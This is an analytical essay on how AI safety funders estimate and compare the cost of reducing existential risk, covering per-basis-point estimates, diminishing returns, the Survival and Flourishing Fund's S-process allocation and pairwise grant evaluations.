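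These valuations estimate what risk reduction is worth, not what it costs. A review of funding thresholds that SoGive, a charity-analysis group, commissioned illustrates the difference with headphones. The reviewer valued a good pair at between $6,000 and $100,000 but could buy one for less than $500. A community with a few billion dollars can't pay what safety is worth, so it has to find the cheapest reductions. The price it should accept depends on what else the money could buy.

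### From $20 billion to $870 billion

The best-known high estimate in the 2021 discussion came from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In an interview, she estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved. A respondent divided this by 10,000 to get $20 billion per basis point and was puzzled that it was so far above everyone else's estimates.

Cotra's estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Her team wanted to know whether funders focused on the long-term future could usefully spend the foundation's entire fortune, so they looked for something robust that could absorb a lot of money. She described the estimate as conservative and thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective. The $20 billion is therefore an upper bound on what a basis point should cost when spending the last dollars of a large budget. A funder who treated it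 as the normal price for AI safety work would fund some very poor projects.

Jones's baseline gives a much higher cost. Spending the first 1% of GDP every year for ten years removes 3.5 basis points of risk. With US GDP at $30 trillion, that costs $3 trillion, or about $870 billion per basis point. At his recommended budget of 15.8% of GDP, the next basis point costs about $2.6 trillion, compared with an average of about $1.4 trillion for those already removed.

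The conversion also reveals a problem in the March 2025 version of Jones's paper. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. In his baseline, spending all of it would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which reduce risk the most, bring a benefit of only about $35,000 for each $85,000 spent. Yet large budgets are optimal in the model, apparently because it compares ten years of spending with the value of a life as if it were one year's spending. This doesn't affect the cost per basis point, which doesn't depend on the value of a life.

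Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that advises funders, modelled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk in general. For each project, it specified the chance of any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the sizes of the possible benefit and harm. In the nine scenarios that the group didn't consider implausible, projects cost between $140 million and $5 billion per basis point of expected risk reduction. A project that costs about $670 million per basis point does roughly ten times as much good per dollar as malaria nets, counting only people alive over the next few generations.

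The inputs are assumptions that Rethink Priorities chose after reviewing what other researchers had considered plausible. The model also assumes constant returns, so the tenth $100 million has the same effect as the next. The group's interactive calculator includes a larger AI project that costs $8 billion to $20 billion. One user worked out that it would remove about 60 basis points of risk over a century. That comes to $130 million to $330 million per basis point, before allowing for the chance of harm. When the user objected that so much money should achieve more, a member of the team gave the argument for an S-shaped curve, that alignment might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that the money wasn't needed.

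| Estimate | Dollars per basis point | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forum answer, taking money away | $25 million | Judgement of marginal cost |
| Forum question's author | $100–300 million | Funding bar |
| Forum answer, losing $2 billion | $154 million | Judgement of marginal cost |
| Rethink Priorities, nine scenarios | $140 million–$5 billion | Assumed cost, constant returns |
| Forum gut estimate | $1 billion | Judgement of marginal cost |
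| Present lives at $5,000 each | $3.5 billion | Value |
| Cotra, pandemic research | $20 billion | Upper bound on marginal cost |
| Future consumption | $70 billion–$100 trillion | Value |
| Jones, first dollar | $870 billion | Assumed marginal cost |

Even with the valuations set aside, Jones's $870 billion is 8,700 times the $100 million estimate, partly because the estimates differ in how much risk they assume can be removed. In Jones's baseline, even unlimited spending removes only 50 basis points, whereas the forum respondent who gave the $50 billion figure thought that amount could remove 700.

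The assumed effectiveness of spending accounts for most of the rest. At the highest effectiveness Jones considers, spending a year's GDP would eliminate 99% of the removable risk. Even then, reducing risk by the first basis point would cost $130 billion. It would cost $100 million on his curve only if $5 billion eliminated 63% of the removable risk. Jones asks what a whole economy could achieve, and his formula makes the first few billion dollars about as effective per dollar as the first trillion.

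Both prices could be right if they apply to different budgets. If risk falls with the logarithm of spending, the cost of reducing it by another basis point is proportional to the amount already spent. If that cost were $100 million after the first $1 billion, it would be $870 billion after $8.7 trillion (a little under a third of annual US GDP). Anyone who uses a price from one end of the curve to make a decision at the other will be wrong about the cost by several orders of magnitude.

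### Dividing the field by its headcount

Many estimates concern careers instead of grants, and the confusion between average and marginal effects is easiest to see in these. In 2022, a forum contributor published a table of how much good a career in AI safety would do under various beliefs about AI. The contributor divided the chance that alignment researchers would collectively avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers.

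A reader pointed out that this is an average effect. A field of 500 people should have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, so the second 500 people must add less than the first 500. The reader suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort reduces the risk by a fixed percentage.

The contributor agreed and added a correction that makes each additional researcher contribute slightly less than the one before, in an exponential decline. The user sets the rate of decline by specifying the fraction h of its current output that the field would achieve at half its size. With u = (1 − h)/h, the marginal effect divided by the average effect is −2u² ln(u)/(1 − u²).

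| Share of the effect that half the field would achieve | Marginal ÷ average, exponential decline | Marginal ÷ average, power curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The last column shows what the same answers would imply if total effect grew as a power of headcount. The choice of curve matters, but answering a single question about half the field gets most people much closer to the marginal effect than dividing the total effect by headcount does. People can also imagine a change that large, whereas few have any intuition about the effect of adding one researcher to a thousand.

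Another reader thought the criticism "more than a little nitpicky", arguing that nobody can determine exactly how results depend on the amount of talent. This reader added that returns might even increase, since a whole organisation might solve problems that no single researcher could, however brilliant. That is a fair objection to any particular correction, but it doesn't justify dividing by headcount, which also assumes a particular relationship, with results proportional to headcount.

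The 2022 table came with an argument for using the average. Newcomers don't know how productive they will be, so they should treat themselves as random draws from the field and expect to contribute its mean. This correctly accounts for differences between people, but not for the order in which they arrive. A newcomer of average ability will still add less than the average if earlier researchers have taken the most promising problems. The Pareto version of the microdoom calculation has the same flaw.

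A later post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, estimates how much each hour of its author's time matters. In the central case, the field has a 50% chance of lowering extinction risk by 5 percentage points, which saves an expected 12.5 billion years of life. Dividing by 2,500 researchers gives 5 million years of life each, or a million for each year they work. An extra researcher would add half that average if the field's effect grows with the square root of the number of researchers, and about an eighth if it grows logarithmically, starting at one researcher.

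A university student took more care in a career calculator published in 2026. By default, it assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the risk by 5%, so an extra year of work reduces the risk less as the field grows. The student has less confidence in this input than in any other. The number comes from a forum comment that suggested 5 to 10%, apparently the same comment in which a reader pointed out the error in 2022. The reader offered those percentages only to illustrate how the arithmetic might work.

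The student estimates that a new graduate would add 1.7 years of quality-adjusted research to a total of about 15,000, that there is a 30% chance nobody equally good would otherwise have done the work, and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.75%. From these figures, the slope of the curve gives about 0.02 microdooms per career. With the calculator's figures of 90 billion present and future people at stake and $5,400 per life saved, a career is worth roughly $9 million in donations to global health charities. The student's published figure is $13.6 million. Dividing the effect of just over two doublings equally among all the researcher-years would produce the higher number, so the student may have partly used an average instead of the slope.

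In May 2026, a member of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, pointed out that the group had estimated the risk at 25%, not the 0.75% the student had attributed to it. The student didn't know where 0.75% had come from. Replacing it with 25% would multiply the result by 33, far more than any correction for diminishing returns on these curves.

### Choosing a threshold without observing the effect

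SoGive commissioned a review to find a price that funders can use without first settling these questions. It fully recommends only two of the ten methods it considers: measuring intermediate outputs, and using sanity checks or thresholds.

According to the review, it is impossible to run randomised trials of risk reduction or to calculate Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors by comparing the outcomes of every possible combination of them. A natural experiment might occasionally help, such as comparing the people a fellowship barely accepted with those it barely rejected, but most projects have too few participants or repetitions for this to work.

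The review rates direct estimates of risk reduction as a "maybe". The estimator assigns a probability to each step between the project and a safer world, then multiplies the probabilities. Very different projects can then be compared in a single unit, but other people may not accept the result, and the estimator may not trust it either. The review also gives a "maybe" to asking several people how much they value one project relative to another, because this takes a lot of time and the reasons behind the answers are hard to see.

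The review is more critical of scoring rubrics. A project that scores twice as highly on a checklist isn't necessarily twice as valuable, so the scores are little help in deciding how to divide money. The review recommends using expert intuition only in moderation and warns against copying other funders, who may have unusual constraints or may be copying someone else. The Long-Term Future Fund, an obvious funder to copy, spent around an hour on each grant.

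People can observe intermediate outputs, such as the later work of a programme's fellows or the passage of a law. A funder can sometimes even measure the marginal effect of money on these outputs, by looking at how much they increased when a budget grew. Comparing a law with a group of trained researchers still takes judgement about how much each is worth. Sanity checks narrow the task to deciding whether a project is clearly above or below some price. That is usually all a funder needs to know, and a very rough estimate may be enough.

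The review proposes a lower and an upper price for reducing existential risk. If the existential risk community could remove all existential risk by spending all its money, each basis point would cost about $5.4 million on average, so funders should eagerly accept anything at that price. The upper price is based on a scenario in which 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years on wages of $20,000 to $200,000 and bring the risk from 100% to zero. That would cost about $3 billion per basis point, and the review advises against funding anything that costs more.

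A benchmark based on technical AI safety research falls between these limits, with a plausible range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The review estimates the value of the whole AI safety community and assigns new entrants a proportional share, so the benchmark includes the headcount error. The author preferred this approach because the effect of a whole community is easier to grasp than that of one researcher. This is a reasonable starting point, but the estimate then needs a correction for diminishing returns, like the one in the 2022 table.

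The benchmark's estimate also depends heavily on how uncertainty is summarised. Its median is $27 million per basis point, but its mean is $94 billion, because research achieves almost nothing in a few simulated cases, which makes the cost per basis point enormous. The mean number of basis points per $1 million is 0.136, which corresponds to only $7.4 million per basis point. For example, suppose a project is equally likely to cost $10 million or $10 billion per basis point. The average cost is about $5 billion per basis point, but a $10 million grant would remove half a basis point in expectation, which works out to $20 million per basis point. A funder with a fixed budget who wants to remove as much risk as possible should therefore average basis points per dollar rather than dollars per basis point.

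### Growth in spending

As the review says, any such benchmark has to change when funding does, and AI safety funding has recently grown very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The post doesn't estimate how much the money reduces risk.

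The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders whose entries add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals are rough because some funders give through others, so the same money can appear twice, and the 2026 column includes targets as well as actual grants. At least one funder with a 2026 figure has none for 2025. The totals also exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

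If the marginal effect depends on annual spending, growth of this size would raise a cost of $100 million per basis point of risk reduction in 2025 to about $330 million in 2026 on a logarithmic curve, or $180 million on a square-root curve. The cost would hardly change on Jones's curve, because $1.85 billion is less than 0.01% of US GDP. If the marginal effect instead depends on all spending to date, the cost would rise less on the first two curves. More capable AI systems might also create new opportunities for safety work, which would shift the curve.

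Two global health funders, for example, recently lowered their thresholds. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that GiveWell lowered its bar that year from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, and Coefficient Giving lowered its own from 2,000 to 1,000. Coefficient Giving will now accept projects expected to do half as much good per dollar, though each charity's work may be as good as before.

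Money may not be the main constraint in AI safety. Its marginal effect depends on whether the people who receive it have time to spend it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. An extra dollar given to Coefficient Giving might therefore do almost nothing in the short run, while the same dollar given directly to a good research group could be useful straight away.

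A reader of the post doubted this, naming five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied that some groups want a wider range of funders, some are waiting for someone to review their requests, and some could do good with more money but not enough to meet the foundation's bar "on the current margin". Only the last reason implies that the foundation has run out of sufficiently good uses for its money. When delays leave cheaper projects unfunded, the bar overstates the cost of the next basis point.

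Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled a much larger increase. In the main scenario, money from the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of the AI company Anthropic raises annual funding from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. The field could use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 funding well, and could not absorb the full amount until 2033. Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast. Its starting point already looks low compared with Manifund's totals, although Chuzeville defines AI safety more narrowly. A lasting surplus would make it more valuable to train researchers and start organisations that could use money later.

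### Work that makes the risk worse

All these cost estimates assume that safety work reduces risk. Critics in the career discussions argue that some of it has increased risk. Research that makes AI systems easier to control can also make them easier to sell, which speeds up AI development. Warnings about powerful AI may have attracted people who then tried to build it. The review for SoGive notes that people in the rationalist community, which was among the first to worry about AI risk, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

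Safety research may also cause less direct harms. Researchers may give decision-makers false confidence or publish ideas that help careless developers. Fixing small failures could prevent a minor disaster that would have made governments take the larger danger seriously. Weak research also takes attention and money that better research needs.

The 2022 career table's reply is that so much is at stake that the harms would have to be very large to outweigh the benefits. This doesn't answer the objection, because the value of the future multiplies an increase in risk as much as a reduction, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The review's answer is that technical safety research does little harm compared with other work on AI risk. That may be true of some research, but the worry about making AI easier to sell is specifically about technical safety research.

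Two of Rethink Priorities' scenarios differ only in the chance that an effect, if there is one, is harmful, which is 10% in one and 45% in the other. The higher chance halves the expected reduction in risk, from 1.6 to 0.8 basis points per $1 billion. The reduction falls only by half because the model makes the typical harm much smaller than the typical benefit. If they were the same size, it would fall to an eighth of its original value. In general, if the harm is k times the benefit, the work is worth doing only if the chance that an effect is good exceeds k/(1 + k).

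The student with the 2026 calculator suggested adding another input for the chance that the work does harm. The critic who had raised the problem thought this would miss the point, and that anyone starting a career in AI safety should first be able to explain why past work did harm and how theirs will avoid it. That seems right where a funder can choose between projects, since learning which ones are likely to backfire is more useful than applying the same discount to all of them.

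The field's record also doesn't determine whether the next grant would raise or lower AI risk. Suppose early warnings about AI did help create the leading laboratories, and that this did more harm than safety researchers have since done good. Spending so far would then have increased the risk on average. But the laboratories now exist whether or not anyone funds more safety work, so another grant to study their systems could still reduce the risk.

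## How grantmakers state and compare the value of funding

A price per basis point can help a funder decide whether a single project is worth its cost. Grantmakers with a hundred applications and a fixed budget also need to know how the applications compare, and how the comparison changes as each applicant receives more money. They usually work this out without putting a number on AI risk.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises the technology investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, asks each of its evaluators, called recommenders, to specify a marginal value function for every applicant. This function is a curve that gives the value of each successive dollar. An algorithm then divides the money by letting the recommenders take turns. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the procedure is called the "S-process", with "S" for simulation, because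 recommenders and the funder can try out many ways of dividing the budget before they commit to one. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* describes the idea as having each recommender say what they would do with every possible budget, and then compete to convince the funder.

### From curves to grants

Zvi Mowshowitz, who served as a recommender in 2021 and 2024, describes the procedure in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). In 2021, recommenders set three inputs for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature of the line between those points. The software drew a straight line by default.

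Tallinn first chooses the recommenders, partly for a mix of perspectives and partly at random. They declare conflicts of interest, read the applications and enter a first set of curves. Over three or four long meetings, they discuss applicants they disagree about and revise their curves. Tallinn decides how much money each recommender will direct. The software then cycles through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 from that recommender's budget to the applicant with the highest marginal value on their curves, given what the applicant has already received from everyone. In 2021, the list also included an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for saving the money for a later round.

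Suppose a single recommender has $500,000 to divide between two applicants, A and B. The recommender values the first dollar to A at 10 and the first dollar to B at 8. Marginal value then falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $400,000 for A and $1 million for B. The software gives the first $80,000 to A, which lowers A's marginal value to 8. It then divides the rest so that the two marginal values stay equal. Because A's marginal value falls faster, A gets $8,000 of every further $33,000 and B gets $25,000.

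| Applicant | Grant | Value of first dollar | Value of last dollar | Average value per dollar | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $182,000 | 10 | 5.45 | 7.7 | 1.40 million |
| B | $318,000 | 8 | 5.45 | 6.7 | 2.14 million |

If the recommender moved $50,000 from B to A, its value would fall from about 5.7 to 4.8 per dollar, though someone who saw only the averages would want to make the move. A's average is higher because its best uses for money are better than B's, but both applicants have already paid for those.

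The values have no units. If a recommender multiplied all their values by ten, the grants would stay the same, so one recommender's 10 isn't comparable with another's. The curves measure progress towards the survival and flourishing of humanity as Tallinn understands it, rather than reductions in AI risk. That goal includes protection against pandemics and several other causes.

The value of the last dollar can change a lot from one round to the next. In 2021, when the fund allocated $9.6 million, good applicants were so scarce that any recommender given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. The last dollars were therefore worth little more than "hold", regardless of how good the average grant was. In 2024, there were more than twice as many applications and their quality was higher, and Mowshowitz found far more that he wanted to fund than he had money for.

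### How the inputs distort the grants

Recommenders had to enter a last useful dollar for each applicant, and the amount the applicant requested was an obvious starting point. When the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, a larger request also makes that value fall more slowly. If A persuades the recommender that it could use $800,000 instead of $400,000, its grant rises from $182,000 to $293,000, even though its first dollar is worth no more.

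Mowshowitz publicly pointed out this incentive after the 2021 round. When he returned in 2024, many applicants asked for far more than they had ever spent, so he rewarded modest requests and marked down aggressive ones. He still guessed that asking for more helped applicants on average, though less than before, and it backfired with at least one recommender.

A straight line also fits badly when an applicant needs a fixed amount. Suppose A needs $200,000 for a project, each of those dollars is worth 10, and anything more is worth nothing. The best division gives A exactly $200,000. But a recommender who enters $200,000 as the last useful dollar and leaves the line straight gives A only $103,000, which loses about 11% of the value the whole budget could have produced. To get the right grant, the recommender would have to claim that A could use about $455,000. Extreme curvature would also produce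 the right grant, but Mowshowitz considered it a hack, and rather dishonest for anyone who took the inputs seriously.

He thought that honest estimates of impact should differ between applicants by orders of magnitude. In 2021 nobody entered values that far apart, and the recommenders mostly ranked the applicants. In the example above, if A's first dollar were worth 100 instead of 10, A should receive $372,000 of the $500,000. A recommender who shrinks such differences to look reasonable will spread the money too evenly.

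The software also doesn't let a curve rise, so recommenders can't enter a threshold. If a project achieves nothing until it has $300,000, they can only approximate this with a flat line at its average value over the whole $300,000. This works if the project gets the full amount, but if the budget runs out partway, the project gets money that achieves nothing, even though the curve gives every dollar the same value.

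### Combining the recommenders

An applicant needs only one enthusiastic recommender to be funded. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, received $1.56 million from the three recommenders on the fund's Freedom Track and $46,000 from the six on its Main Track. The smaller amount doesn't show that the Main Track recommenders thought poorly of the institute, because once one group has supplied most of the money an applicant can use, more money has a low marginal value on every recommender's curve.

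This gives recommenders a reason to misstate their values. Suppose Ann has $100,000 and Ben has $200,000, and three projects need $100,000 each. Ann ranks P first and Q second, while Ben ranks R first and P second. If both are honest, Ann pays for P, and Ben pays for R and then for something further down his list. If Ann pretends to prefer Q, she pays for Q, Ben pays for R and P, and both of Ann's top choices get funded. Mowshowitz believed that his colleagues in 2021 had resisted such temptations, and he credited their cooperative spirit rather than the rules.

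Recommenders' opposition counts for much less than their enthusiasm. A recommender who thinks an applicant would do harm can enter zero, but so can one who finds the applicant dull, and another recommender can fund it anyway. Mowshowitz suggested after 2021 that recommenders should be able to enter negative numbers. In the 2025 results, recommenders could publicly disown a recommendation, and at least two did so for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000. The difference between no value and negative value matters a great deal in AI safety, where critics argue that some work has raised the risk.

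The Survival and Flourishing Fund has partly made up for the emphasis on enthusiasm by introducing an artificial recommender, which allocates money using the average of all the recommenders' curves. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes this as an equally weighted average, and the 2025 version gives each recommender equal influence. In 2025, the average recommender accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research group FAR AI, more than all the human recommenders together. Averaging the curves requires a way to combine different people's scales. Giving each person equal influence is a convention, and it doesn't establish that the same number means the same amount of good to two people.

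Tallinn also specifies his own curves for the value of letting each recommender direct more money, and these can have as much effect as anything the recommenders enter. The fund had estimated that the Freedom Track would direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but its recommenders directed $14 million of the $34.3 million total, up from $3.3 million in 2024.

### Changes since 2021

By 2024, recommenders could describe a curve with a set of linear equations instead of the original three inputs. Mowshowitz says this made it easy to give very high priority to an applicant's first $100,000 and put little or no value on the rest. In the example of a definite plan, a recommender could now enter 10 for every dollar up to $200,000 and zero after that, and A would receive the right amount.

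Recommenders may not enter what they believe, even with better software. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round reports that an experienced colleague's curves initially reached zero by $1.7 million for every applicant, and that the colleague changed them after a discussion. Another recommender, who may have been that colleague, replied that the original curves made more sense in context but otherwise agreed with the criticism.

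Recommenders also have little time. In 2024, each had well over 100 applications to consider and roughly $1 million at stake. Mowshowitz compared the work to blitz chess and read most applications only once. In 2026 there were about 200 applications. The critical recommender says that the fund had promised a 30-hour commitment, but that the required tasks took much longer. Someone from the fund's side answered that recommenders only had to skim all the applications and form opinions on 50. Even so, a recommender who spent the full 30 hours on those 50 would have had 36 minutes for each curve.

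Since 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has filtered applications before its main round by generally requiring a "speculation grant" from one of a group of trusted individuals, who can send money quickly. The fund later replenishes these individuals' budgets according to how highly the main recommenders rate their choices. This rewards them for predicting the recommenders' ratings, which may not match the good that the grants do. The fund says it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, so the round provides no later check on the judgment of the speculation grantors or the recommenders.

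The 2025 round added matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises money on condition that an applicant raises some elsewhere. Applicants choose the matching rate. FAR AI chose 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it has to raise about $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000. The algorithm counts the effect of the outside money in the applicant's favour. How much credit a pledge should get depends on how many of the outside donors would have given without it, either to the applicant or to another safety group. The critical recommender from 2026 suspects that several colleagues left the pledge settings at their defaults.

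For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It also planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and a budget of $2 million to $4 million. The software can equalise marginal values within a round, but the split between rounds is decided in advance.

### The next $5 million

The curves extend beyond the actual grants, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund can calculate where additional money would go. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates budgets $5 million and $15 million larger. The table compares each organisation's share of the original round with its share of the additional money, both calculated from the fund's figures.

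| Organisation | Share of original $34.3 million | Share of next $5 million | Share of following $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5.9% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Palisade Research | 3.3% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| METR | 1.6% | 4.4% | 9.9% |

A donor with $5 million who copied the proportions of the original round would give the AI Futures Project nearly 15 times as much as the simulation recommends. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would get about a third of what the simulation recommends. The recommended share for the AI Futures Project is small because the $2 million it had already received covered most of what the recommenders thought it could use well.

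The last column is less reliable. Tallinn's own curves covered only the first $5 million of extra money, so the fund divided the next $10 million among recommenders in proportion to his existing preferences. The simulations also show only where the money would go, not how much less each additional $5 million would achieve than the $5 million before it, which a funder would need to know to set the budget.

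### Comparing grants in pairs

People who can't draw a curve may still be able to judge that one grant did three times as much good as another. In pairwise comparison, an evaluator makes many such judgements, and an analyst combines them into a scale. Nine grants form 36 pairs, but eight well-chosen ratios are enough to place all nine. The analyst can use extra ratios to check whether the answers are consistent. An evaluator who says grant A was three times as valuable as B, and B four times as valuable as C, should also say that A was twelve times as valuable as C.

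In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Nuño Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine grants. The grants ranged from $100,000 for the research group AI Impacts to $1,145,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. He recruited researchers whose judgement he trusted and who knew something about AI safety, and he briefed them on the grants beforehand. Some complained that the briefing included his own opinions, and he later thought he should have kept it closer to the facts.

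He asked for the value of each grant in hindsight, compared with what would have happened without it. A grant to an excellent project could therefore have been nearly worthless if somebody else would have funded the project.

The researchers first compared pairs of grants in an app. They could answer with a range, such as "1 to 10 times as valuable", which the app treated as a 90% interval. They then estimated the same values with a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant in its category, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One participant called this part painful.

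Sempere showed the researchers the results of both methods and asked for a best guess. About a month after the first estimates, he held an hour-long discussion and asked them to divide roughly 100 units of value among the grants. Some found this easier than comparing pairs. Before the discussion, one researcher had used only the app, and another read the notes instead of attending.

Surprisingly, the two 90% intervals that the same researcher gave for the same grant often didn't overlap. Differences in expertise or values can't explain this, because only the method had changed. Confusion about the question might partly explain it, since Sempere wasn't sure he had made clear whether he wanted the range of values a grant might really have had or the uncertainty in its expected value. He also thought most of the intervals were too narrow, often spanning only a factor of ten.

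Before the discussion, many researchers gave most of the total value to a single grant and almost none to several others. One gave 71% to the grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, 3.3 times as much as to the next best. The researchers also disagreed about whether some grants had done harm. Negative values caused a problem because Sempere had planned to combine the estimates with a geometric mean, which doesn't work for a mix of positive and negative numbers.

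After the discussion, the researchers' intervals mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, one researcher's interval ran from 0.1 to 1,000, another's from 48 to 90 and a third's from −16 to 54. The other three began between 20 and 41 and ended between 124 and 233. All six include the values from 48 to 54, but the researchers agreed less than this suggests, because one interval is so wide that it would overlap with almost any other and another allows that the grant did harm. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, since social pressure could also have produced it. He suggests having a separate group make its own estimates, which would be a much better test.

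The exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or about 3 to 5 hours per grant. He estimated that one or two people working full-time, or perhaps one person working half-time, could evaluate every grant the effective altruism community makes in a year. For important decisions, though, he recommends explicitly modeling how each grant would have its effect.

Sempere asked about whole grants, so the answers measure block effects and don't show what one more dollar would have done. In the earlier example, a consistent evaluator would say that B's grant did 1.5 times as much good as A's, since 2.14 million is about 1.5 times 1.40 million. But A's grant did 1.15 times as much good per dollar as B's, and the next dollar would do equal good at either. To find marginal value through pairwise comparison, Sempere would have had to ask about small additions to the grants, such as another $20,000 for each.

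Ratios have a considerable advantage when two grants reduce the same risk, because people can agree that one did three times as much as the other even if they disagree about how large the risk is. Sempere makes a similar point about changes in what people value. If the future turns out to be larger than expected, the absolute value of every grant changes, but the ratios between grants may stay much the same.

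### A survey with one unit for everything

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* compares a wider range of things, including journalists, think tanks and changes in government policy. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmaking, to value them all in a single unit. He kept 50 of the 61 responses and excluded the rest, mostly because the respondents had failed a question that checked whether they understood the task.

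The survey's unit of value was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme like MATS. It specified a researcher "at the center, not the margin", meaning a typical graduate rather than the one the programme would admit if it grew slightly. By the median answer, $1 million given to a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's aims was worth eight such researchers, or $125,000 each. The blogger rounded this to $100,000 and warned that individual answers varied widely.

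This exchange rate mixes two kinds of value. The $1 million is added to what grantmakers already have, so its value is a block effect at the current level of spending. The researcher's value is closer to an average over the programme's graduates. If the next graduate is worth only 80% as much as a typical one, the same answers imply a value of $100,000 for that graduate.

The distinction came up when a commenter who knew MATS's costs noted that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. Another reader objected that the marginal graduate must be worse than the median, and that other people had paid for much of a graduate's earlier preparation. The commenter broadly agreed with the first point but thought the effect was small, because mentors choose their own scholars by different criteria and an additional place may allow a new mentor to take part. The commenter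 also said the sixth cohort was larger and more skilled than any before it.

On the commenter's figures, expanding the programme would be worthwhile if the next graduate was worth at least about a quarter as much as a typical one, so the respondents' use of an average may not change the decision. The choice of an average would matter much more if the programme were already near the limit of available talent, or if training costs outside the programme were large.

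Readers argued most about government policy. The medians implied that improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about the same as $8.1 million for a grantmaker, 13 technical AI academics or 32.5 good video explainers. One reader thought this value was absurdly low because the government can make binding rules for all the leading laboratories. Another replied that the best think tanks were asking for only $2 million to $5 million each and seemed influential, so $8 million might buy such an improvement.

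Another commenter complained that "5%" was very badly defined. Under the interpretation they found most natural, the government's competence in dealing with AI risk was close to zero, so adding 5% to it would be easy. They said any clarification would probably "wildly swing" the answer. Someone then quoted the definition included in the survey, but admitted that it was still poor. The commenter agreed that it was better, but said they would probably still choose the video explainers.

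The comparison with video explainers shows a weakness of using one common unit. Respondents valued each item in researchers, and readers then divided one median by the other. Nobody asked respondents whether they would exchange a five-point improvement in national policy for 32.5 videos. Sempere's repeated comparisons could reveal that kind of inconsistency, but a survey with one question per item can't. One reader found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, with similar patterns for outreach and technical research. This suggests that the answers reflected real opinions, though it isn't evidence that those opinions were right.

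### From relative value to risk

The main results of these exercises are not in units of risk. If researchers knew how much one grant had reduced the probability of catastrophe, they could use the ratios to calculate the effect of the others. Sempere's tree had a place for such a number at the top. One participant estimated that a year of Christiano's work reduced existential risk by 0.03%. That is 3 basis points if the figure is absolute, but 0.3 basis points if it is relative to a 10% risk, and the tenfold difference would carry through to every grant below it in the tree.

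Sempere also tried to estimate directly how the Centre for the Governance of AI, the group behind the Oxford grant, had affected risk. He assumed a 12% chance that somebody would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, before 2030. If that happened, he assumed a 30% chance that it would be in Britain, and if it was in Britain, a 90% chance that the company DeepMind would build it. He guessed that the centre's work had raised the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%, mainly because DeepMind had hired the centre's leader, Allan Dafoe, for a senior role in strategy and governance.

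Sempere put the result at 8.1 basis points, but the numbers he lists multiply to 16.2. He seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he reported 52 basis points, but those ranges produce a mean of about 5, so he appears to have misplaced a decimal point. Sempere prefers explicit models for important decisions because other people can examine each step. These mistakes somewhat support this view, because nobody could have found a similar slip in a researcher's intuitive comparison of two grants.

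Even with correct arithmetic, the estimate would still depend on the five-point improvement, which Sempere thought could reasonably be anything from less than half a point to more than five. The estimate also covers all of the centre's work, while the grant was for $429,770. To estimate the marginal effect, he would have had to ask how much lower the 55% would have been if the centre had received slightly less money.

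## What more compute buys

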